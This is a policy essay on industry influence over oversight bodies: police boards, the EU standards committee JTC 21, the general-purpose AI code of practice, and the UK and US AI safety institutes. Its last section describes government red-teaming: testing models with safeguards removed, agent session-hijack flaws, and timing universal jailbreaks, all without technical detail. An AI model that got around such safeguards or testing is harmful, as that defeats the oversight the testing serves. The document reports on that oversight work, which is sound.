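Stronger boards might attract more people to their meetings, but residents' survey answers don't show that they would come, since people may not do what they say they would. Krishnamurthy also watched about 110 hours of recordings from 78 oversight meetings in Dallas, Pittsburgh and Albany. Members of the public made 62 comments in total, and most of the meetings had none.

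### Police members as a separate question

Schiff and colleagues gave everyone the same description of the board, which said nothing about its members. Krishnamurthy's study of police conduct did not examine who sat on boards either. Krishnamurthy cites related work suggesting that boards may deter police violence when the police department has many minority officers, but that work concerns the race of the officers, not the occupation of the board's members.

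The Santa Barbara Independent reports that 65% of 1,040 residents polled in Santa Barbara, California, would let people with a law enforcement background serve on a planned police oversight board, though some of those wanted them to have left the job at least five years earlier. Yet 68% would bar relatives of people with such backgrounds. Elise White, whose organisation ran the poll, said residents thought relatives might have the same biases without any of the expertise. If so, many residents accept some risk of bias in exchange for knowledge of policing. But the poll asked only about eligibility, so it doesn't show whether people would trust a finding more or less if a former officer had voted on it.

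The commission designing the board was more evenly divided. It twice voted 6–5 to exclude current and former officers, then split 5–5 over admitting retired officers who had worked outside the county and been retired for at least five years. Louis Reynaud, a commissioner and former officer in Oakland, argued that a board can't change police culture without some mutual trust. Another commissioner, Rich Sander, replied that a police liaison officer would already attend meetings. He also worried that people give police officers' opinions extra weight, and admitted that he does so himself.

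Leaving the police out doesn't guarantee independence either. *Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement*, by De Angelis, Rosenthal and Buchner, describes the police commissions that American cities set up between the 1880s and the 1920s. The political appointees who served on them knew little about policing and tended to become highly deferential to police executives. The Council says members of some modern boards also come to share the police point of view after working with officers. Civilians who depend on the police to explain the job may be easier to influence than someone who already understands it.

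Cities tend to change several things at once when they reform police oversight, so even good records of who sat on every board would not show how much the seats affected findings or public trust. In Washington, D.C., four of the five members of the oversight board must have no current ties to law enforcement. The Scholars Strategy Network's *How Civilian Review Boards Can Further Police Accountability and Improve Community Relations* attributes the success of the city's oversight office largely to its independence from the police, but the office also has access to all body-camera footage, input from the city council and a substantial outreach programme. St. Paul's reforms also changed more than the votes.

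Comparing panels within one board avoids much of this problem, because they all share the board's powers, budget and access to evidence. New York already rotates its members. If it assigned them to cases at random and sent some cases to panels without a police designee, researchers could measure the effect of that seat the way Jordan and Kim measured the effect of a supervisor.

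## The European committee that writes AI standards

The European committee that writes AI standards turns the duties in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, into detailed requirements that companies can follow. Employees of those companies help write the requirements, and the committee's critics and the European Commission disagree about how many take part. The committee does not publish its members' employers, so outsiders cannot make a comparison similar to the one in New York, where journalists obtained records of how each board member voted.

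The committee is called Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies from 34 European countries, set it up in June 2021. It works mainly on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in schools, workplaces, courts and critical infrastructure. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

### From Article 17 to EN 18286

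Article 17 of the Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI to have a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for checking their own work. In May 2023, before the Act passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including quality management. It amended the request in 2025 to match the final law.

National standards bodies then name experts, who join one or more of JTC 21's five working groups. The group on "operational aspects" took on quality management. Its members propose text and negotiate until they reach a consensus. The experts represent themselves and their employers, not their countries.

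Once a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body, even if they don't belong to it. The national bodies vote on the draft at this stage and normally vote again on the final text. The Commission then assesses the standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The legal presumption of compliance applies only after citation.

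| Step | Who decides | What company employees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | the Commission | no formal role |
| Choice of experts | national standards bodies | join through any country where the company has an office |
| Drafting | a working group, by consensus | write, edit and contest the text |
| Public enquiry | national standards bodies | comment, and help set the national position |
| Final vote | national standards bodies | help decide how their country votes |
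| Citation | the Commission | no formal role |

Companies therefore draft the standards and share in the national votes, but they do not make the final decision. In St. Paul and New York, by contrast, the head of the police department could reject whatever the board decided. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without voting. They explain the law but do not draft. If a standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it or write its own "common specifications". Governments and the European Parliament can also object after the Commission cites a standard.

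### Who is on the committee

The best-known figures come from *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying. The group relied mostly on LinkedIn searches to identify 143 people apparently involved in JTC 21.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
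| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) repeated that figure, but the figure is a poor measure of Big Tech's presence. The campaigners list at least 18 current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google, Intel, Oracle, Qualcomm and Huawei, about one in eight of the people they found. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, in fields including telecoms and medical devices.

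The campaigners could not confirm every membership, and they acknowledge that the list is incomplete. They saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports being a member. That seems optimistic, since a consultant has more to gain from advertising this work than a civil servant does. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts took part. If $N$ people belong to the committee, the true share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere in the range

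$$\frac{78}{N} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{78 + (N - 143)}{N},$$

depending on who the missing people are. For 200 members, that is 39% to 68%. The range is wider still if the committee is larger, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* put attendance at a May 2025 meeting at more than 300 experts.

The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman cites a competing count from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent to members in March 2025. The results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

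Much of the disagreement may come from how consultants are counted. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample had described themselves as independent, industry's share would drop from 55% to 38%, and the two sides' accounts could be consistent. Some consultants are surely independent, but they don't have to declare who pays them. People involved in the process told the campaigners that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. The questionnaire results are behind a login, so outsiders can't see how the questionnaire classified consultants or how many members answered.

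The evidence on national committees is firmer because a few of them publish their membership, and these committees also have more influence on the votes. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry supplied more than half of the members of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 Dutch members. Civil society supplied 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members. Large companies can sit on several of these committees at once. One expert recalled a meeting in which people from seven countries seemed to agree because they made very similar points, but they all turned out to have "the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on.

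Even these lists probably understate the influence of people whose employers pay them to attend. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote standards. If so, who employs those five matters far more than the overall percentages, and no published count covers those writers' employers.

CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts members from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission says it can see only which national body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, and proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would shut out every company that provides AI and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good argument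 against banning conflicts of interest, but not against publishing members' employers, which would exclude no one. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. It also argued that releasing working documents would harm the two organizations' commercial interests.

Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open.

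### Taking part without a vote

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They can join discussions and submit opinions but can't vote. In slides for a meeting of CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described its right to submit opinions as "nice to have" but limited in power. It could try to influence votes through the national bodies, but it does not have 34 experts, one for each body.

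The four do hold some useful positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. Some of those firms presumably sell AI, so its role is a check on large companies more than on the industry as a whole. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits it with contributing to the quality management standard from the beginning.

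Taking part requires membership fees, travel and, above all, time. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback while attending meetings is a full-time job. Someone at another non-profit waited nine months to get access to documents. Even reading a draft can be expensive. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the German standards body charged at least €149.80 for the draft on quality management while it was asking the public for comments.

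The EU pays part of these costs. The Commission reports average annual grants of €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC for all their standards work, not only AI. Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million. The Commission says this funding offsets most of the organisations' costs, while ETUC says only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. Both can be true, because the grants pay for a presence at European level but fall far short of covering participation in the national committees, where most of the votes are worked out.

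### The international standard that the Commission rejected

JTC 21 sometimes starts from existing international standards. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have their own AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, and iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* lists adopting SC 42's standards among the things JTC 21 should consider. Under agreements between the European and international bodies, international standards take priority if they meet European legal requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Company representatives had edited six of seven international standards with a named editor, and a Huawei executive chaired SC 42. The consumer and labour groups with a right to attend JTC 21 have no automatic place on SC 42.

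The text for Article 17 nearly came by this route. SC 42 had already produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI. An expert who served on both committees said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it in Europe. A Microsoft employee edited both the international standard and the European project.

The international text had two problems. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, explained that it dealt with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. It also defined risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, under the international definition, a company selling software that ranks job applicants might weigh unfair rejections against the revenue it would lose by fixing the software. Under the Act, lost revenue does not offset unfair rejections in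 that way.

The committee eventually agreed to write a separate European standard, EN 18286, going through the international one line by line and keeping whatever fitted the Act. The Commission also formally assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing both its concept of risk and its overall aim.

The Commission's ruling and the chair's objection are on the record. The claim that Big Tech sought the international text rests largely on one anonymous expert, who spoke to a group that campaigns against corporate influence. The claim does fit the companies' interest in one standard for every market. The minutes and working documents are not public, so outsiders can't trace individual sentences to the people who proposed them.

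Large developers apparently lost this dispute, even though one of their employees was the editor. They probably lost partly because the definition of risk came from the Act rather than the committee, and the Commission could refuse to cite a text that ignored it. The same expert said that nobody had challenged the international definition at SC 42, where neither condition applied. The dispute also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

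### What developers know and what they prefer

The Commission defends industry's role because turning legal duties into technical specifications takes people who know the technology, and because companies are the standards' main users. Technical knowledge matters because, under the Commission's own checklist, tests must be reproducible and requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Someone who has repeatedly measured the errors of a working product is more likely to know which measurements stay stable when the data change.

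The committee has lacked some of this knowledge and has been open about it. James Davenport leads its working group on bias, and in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, his slides on a planned bias standard, he marked the section on how to measure bias "help welcomed". He also wanted more input on managing datasets. He invited people to seek nomination to the group or email him suggestions and papers, so at least some of the missing expertise could come from people without a seat.

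Developers can also ignore a standard they find unworkable, since following one is voluntary. A company may show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and regulators would then have to assess each company's method separately. This gives the drafters a reason to listen to developers, but developers' leverage is limited because the presumption of conformity is valuable and most companies will put up with some inconvenience to get it.

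Critics worry that the standards developers call workable will often be lists of procedures. A standard on bias could require a company to examine its data, record any imbalance and take steps to correct it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, pointed out that a company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates. Hallensleben agreed that the focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. He also said that many participants preferred standards about best practice to enforceable requirements.

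The Act also says that the risk remaining after a company's precautions must be "acceptable", without giving a number. Choosing a number means deciding how much discrimination or danger the public must tolerate, and engineers are not qualified to decide that just because they can measure an error rate. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that some commentators see for CEN and CENELEC. The two bodies could answer such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they could seek a consensus among people with opposing interests, which may be impossible while methods of detecting bias remain unsettled.

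Developers are not solely to blame for either weakness. Legislators chose to leave the thresholds open, and Article 17 requires procedures, so a standard for it would almost have to include them. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were. Without records of who argued for what, nobody can say how many of those problems came from companies protecting themselves rather than from a lack of good measurements.

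### Missed deadlines and a smaller drafting group

The standards were due by August 2025, a year before most duties for high-risk AI were to apply. That April, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) still predicted that drafts would reach public consultation one after another that summer, but in late October the consultation on the quality management draft had still not opened.

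A 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time it takes to build consensus, and the many experts who had joined without experience drafting standards. Wider participation may therefore have slowed the work. Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies were stalling on purpose to keep decisions at the international level, but they offered no direct evidence of intent. Delay helps companies that want to avoid the duties, but it hurts those that want to know what to build. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, showing that someone benefited does not prove capture.

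In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took two unusual steps to speed up work on the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft without the final vote if the national bodies approved it at public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that the boards had earlier postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

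MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people inside the committee opposed the decision, and CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) describes members' warnings that it could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the consumer, labour, environmental and small-business organisations, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

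Both measures shift influence toward people who were already well placed. The most active experts are likely to be those whose employers pay for their time, though they may include some from ANEC or a university. CEN and CENELEC said that when the final vote is skipped, they would address comments from the enquiry in the *next* version of the standard. People who can't afford a seat rely on the enquiry to be heard, so their objections might not affect the version that companies use first. It is unclear how strictly this rule was applied, because ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes a new calendar that still set aside limited time for resolving comments.

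The delay eventually changed the law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, days before those duties were to apply. Its recitals cite the late standards as one reason that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. National governments had also been slow to set up their own systems for checking compliance. Companies have a large presence on the committee that ran late, and they gained extra time before the rules applied to them. This is a weakness in the design even if nobody planned it, because the Act made the standards so useful for compliance that their absence became an argument for postponing the duties.

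EN 18286 was the first standard the process produced. Its approval vote closed on June 11, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication the following month. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. No other standard the Commission requested appears to have become a harmonised standard by early December. Companies can therefore rely on a harmonised standard for their internal procedures, but apparently not yet for how accurate a high-risk system must be or how much bias its data may contain.

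## The European code of practice: developers consulted, independent chairs drafting

On JTC 21, company employees write the text of the standards. For the code of practice on general-purpose AI models, the EU let developers comment but not draft. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 participants. Developers had no vote on the text, but they had separate workshops with the drafters, and each developer could refuse to sign the code.

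The AI Act only outlines developers' duties, and the code describes practical ways to meet them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities.

### Who wrote the drafts and who could comment

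The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, ran the process. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to take part. The office appointed independent experts who had applied, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs write that the office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial conflict of interest.

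A financial screen excludes a developer's shareholder or paid adviser, but it can admit someone who has absorbed the industry's outlook, the route to capture that Kwak describes. Still, the office found people who knew the field without letting developers pick them. In New York, by contrast, the police commissioner picks the only board members with police experience.

In each round, participants could comment at working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs also met developers separately because, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers were the code's "main addressees".

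The consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS helped the office as outside contractors. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reported that all three had ties to developers. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also paying members of CEPS. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two groups then took the matter to the European Ombudsman.

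Insiders said the firms mostly organised meetings and collected questions, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. When hundreds of organisations comment within two weeks, whoever summarises the comments decides which objections to keep separate. Nobody has shown that the firms slanted a summary. The Commission had asked bidders to declare conflicts of interest, but the campaigners could not find out what the firms answered.

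### What changed between the drafts

The chairs produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the final text to July 10, 2025. The campaigners obtained confidential lobbying papers by Google and Microsoft, so outsiders can compare some of the companies' requests with the changes that followed.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
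|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | a systemic risk that developers must assess | optional, for "potential consideration" | not on the list of named risks, but developers must look for risks to fundamental rights |
| Copyright in other people's datasets | "due diligence" | "reasonable efforts" to get information | no separate duty |
| Output that infringes copyright | a ban on infringing uses | "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | safeguards to prevent it, and a ban on infringing uses |

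Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional, and the third draft made it so. The change may reflect the companies' influence, but the chairs also had a legal reason for it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. However, one of the Act's recitals mentions harmful bias and discrimination as a risk of these models. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission with "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act.

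The final text is weaker on discrimination than the second draft but somewhat stronger than the third. It requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Looking for discrimination is therefore no longer optional, though the developer decides whether what it finds counts as systemic.

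Copyright was the most bitterly contested subject. Google and Microsoft objected that the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof" by making them demonstrate that they had complied. The final text dropped that duty for datasets obtained from others, giving the companies most of what they wanted on that point. It was firmer than the third draft on model output. The law firm Kennedys notes that signatories must also copy only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web and must skip sites that courts or authorities have recognised as blatant commercial infringers. The code does not require the title-by-title list of training works that writers had wanted.

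Developers also resisted outside evaluation of their models, though a campaigner who followed the talks said this was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. The third draft required an independent outside assessment of systemic risk before release, unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe. The final text still requires independent evaluators, but only to test the model rather than assess its risks as a whole. A developer can go without them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

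Civil society groups, copyright holders and members of parliament objected to the third draft, and some of its concessions had disappeared by July. No public record shows whose objections persuaded the chairs. Similarly, the changes in the third draft followed requests from the companies, but that does not prove the requests caused them.

### Too much access, or too little

The campaigners complained mainly about the developers' workshops. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the invited organisations, which implies a little over 30 in total. About 350 other organisations could attend only the working groups and plenaries. Participants in those meetings submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der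 Geest of the rights group Article 19 said organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

Google had complained of the opposite in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. It was right about headcount, since developers were about 8% of the nearly 400 approved organisations, but nobody voted, so headcount mattered much less than whether the drafters heard an argument and could ask about it. A workshop for 30 companies allows that far better than a call in which hundreds of people compete to ask ten questions.

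The Commission did not answer the campaigners before they published. Its description of the process said the AI Office was "ensuring transparency" into the developers' workshops, but participants said they never received the promised minutes. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was more forgiving and described a compromise, since the Act did not require the office to include civil society at all. Complaints continued into the last weeks of drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process.

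The companies complained that the code went beyond the law. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft told EU governments much the same. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the rules as overly prescriptive and the working groups as "led by members of civil society". Euronews reported that the US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

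Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". According to the final text, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the code is guidance that adds no new obligations. Even so, a detailed way of meeting a vague duty may require more than the minimum a court would accept.

In at least one place, the code may demand less than the law. The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy their models use, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the code excuses them from this in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. The dispute led the European Ombudswoman to open an inquiry on February 19, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*) and ask the Commission to explain its position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman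 asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If the Commission is right about its powers, a developer that wins a small exemption during drafting keeps it unless the Commission rejects the entire code.

### The power to refuse

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signatories can rely on the code to show compliance, and that the AI Office will focus on whether they follow it. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in other ways, such as comparing their own measures with the code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

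Suppose that following the code costs a developer $c$, proving compliance another way costs $a$, and the extra scrutiny costs $s$. Signing then pays when

$$c < a + s.$$

Drafters who want more signatures can lower $c$ by asking for less, and regulators can raise $s$ by enforcing the law. In spring 2025 the Commission's enforcement powers were still more than a year away, so the pressure to win signatures was mostly pressure to weaken the text. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" without developers' signatures, and that the drafters wanted to offer the companies enough to make them sign. Police departments don't have comparable leverage, because officers cannot opt out of a complaints board.

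Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed.

The total of 22 is lower than the 29 that a compliance newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), counted in February. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the list does not include reasons for the difference. The six large developers named above were signatories on both dates.

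### The code in use

In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to help companies apply the code consistently. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that most signatories joined. The Commission publishes the list of members, whereas CEN and CENELEC do not publish one for JTC 21.

At its fourth meeting, in July, the taskforce examined clauses that let a developer change its safety approach if competitors release increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office insisted that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances. How strictly a regulator interprets "exceptional" can matter as much as a change of wording in a draft, but the civil society groups that commented on the drafts are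 not members of the taskforce. They do have places on a separate advisory forum, which covers the whole AI Act and elected one commercial and one non-commercial co-chair in November.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the period before those requests as very cooperative. By November the office was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

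Much still depends on developers' own judgments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, which warns that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological risk tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Developers may have wanted this discretion, which would be a failure of independence. Alternatively, the drafters may have had no settled method to prescribe, and giving developers a vote would not have filled that gap in expertise.

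No revised code appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Commission has instead published guidance on the existing text, such as *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and signatories would have to sign any new version, so developers could refuse each one.

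### Influence without a vote

Developers could share what they knew without voting, and the chairs say they drew on developers' experience. It is harder to tell how much this improved the code. The requests that have become public mostly sought lighter duties, but lobbying papers reveal little about what engineers may have explained in the workshops.

Most of the companies the code regulates accepted the design, but other groups were less accepting. Reporters Without Borders walked out, and some groups that stayed feared they were endorsing a text they could barely influence. Wide acceptance among developers is also ambiguous evidence of the code's quality, since they would sign either a well-made code or an undemanding one.

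The chairs were more independent than JTC 21 in one clear respect, because they did not need consensus. They could restore some of the duties they had loosened in March without first getting developers to agree. But they still needed developers to sign the code, even though developers had no vote on it. Publishing the workshop minutes and each developer's written comments beside the successive drafts would let outsiders tell technical corrections from requests for lighter duties and see which the chairs accepted.

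## Government safety institutes that depend on developers for access

A developer that refuses to sign the European code of practice still has to obey the AI Act. The government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States have no similar law to rely on. Developers hold no seats or votes at either institute, but neither institute can test an unreleased model unless the company that built it agrees.

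The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science and technology ministry, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its American counterpart also began as an AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Both institutes study whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get around its safeguards.

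*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. CAISI is in the same position.

### One test, step by step

Government institutes test unreleased models under agreements with the developers. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated the earlier ones to match the Trump administration's priorities. The UK's AISI had run its first test of an unreleased model by early 2024, after leading companies agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to cooperate on testing.

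The institute decides which models to ask for. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it could not test every model, so it chose them by estimated risk, using indicators such as the computing power used in training.

The developer decides which version to hand over. Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects dates from developers' and evaluators' documents. A developer may keep adjusting a model after sharing a snapshot, so the released version may behave differently from the one the institute tested.

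A finished model will usually refuse to help with a biological weapon, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge to help. Testers therefore also want a version that doesn't refuse, and NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Such a version would be dangerous if it leaked, so a developer can have legitimate reasons for limiting what it shares. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, held workshops that matched each type of outside access to the risks it creates.

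Time is often short. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before its launch. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing, in which a worrying result at one level leads to the next:

- automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report;
- tests with more manual work, such as new methods of attack, which take another one to two weeks;
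- extensive testing by human experts, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people do a harmful task, which can take several weeks.

A week is therefore barely enough for the first level, and a model that raised concerns at every level could need more than a month. An invented example shows what the lost time might cost. If testers have a constant chance $p$ of finding a particular flaw on any day, their chance of finding it within $T$ days is

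$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

With a daily chance $p$ of 5%, testers would find the flaw 30% of the time within a week and 79% of the time within 30 days. In practice, the chance changes from day to day, since testers find the easy flaws first and may spend the first days getting the model to run.

The institutes' public descriptions don't make clear whether a developer can delay a report or delete an embarrassing sentence from the draft. A developer has to see the findings to fix any problems, and it has a fair claim to remove trade secrets. But if it can also delay the report or make other cuts, readers of the published version would have no way of knowing whether it had done so.

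AISI said in 2024 that it aimed to publish only a selection of its results and would restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It also said that it was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. Developers make those decisions themselves, much as the police commissioner decides on police discipline in New York.

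| Step | What the developer controls | What the institute controls |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | whether to sign | which models to ask for |
| Model | the version, and whether its safeguards are on | whether the access is good enough to be worth testing |
| Time | when access starts and when the model launches | which tests to run first |
| Testing | technical help and inside information | the questions, methods and scoring |
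| Findings | whether to fix a flaw | what to tell its own government |
| Publication | its own account of the test, and any right of review in the agreement | which results to publish, within the agreement's limits |
| Release | the final decision | nothing |

The institutes have the most control over the testing itself, while the developer controls most of what happens before and after. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model to pass its tests.

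### What the tests have found

Voluntary testing has led to fixes. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An intruder who combined them with another attack could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said its work with OpenAI and Anthropic had benefited from access to tools and details of safeguards that the companies do not make public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

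Safeguards have also improved. The UK government reported that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours with a later generation of models, roughly 40 times as long. AISI may deserve some of the credit, but developers employ their own testers too, and nobody has compared models that AISI tested with similar ones that it didn't.

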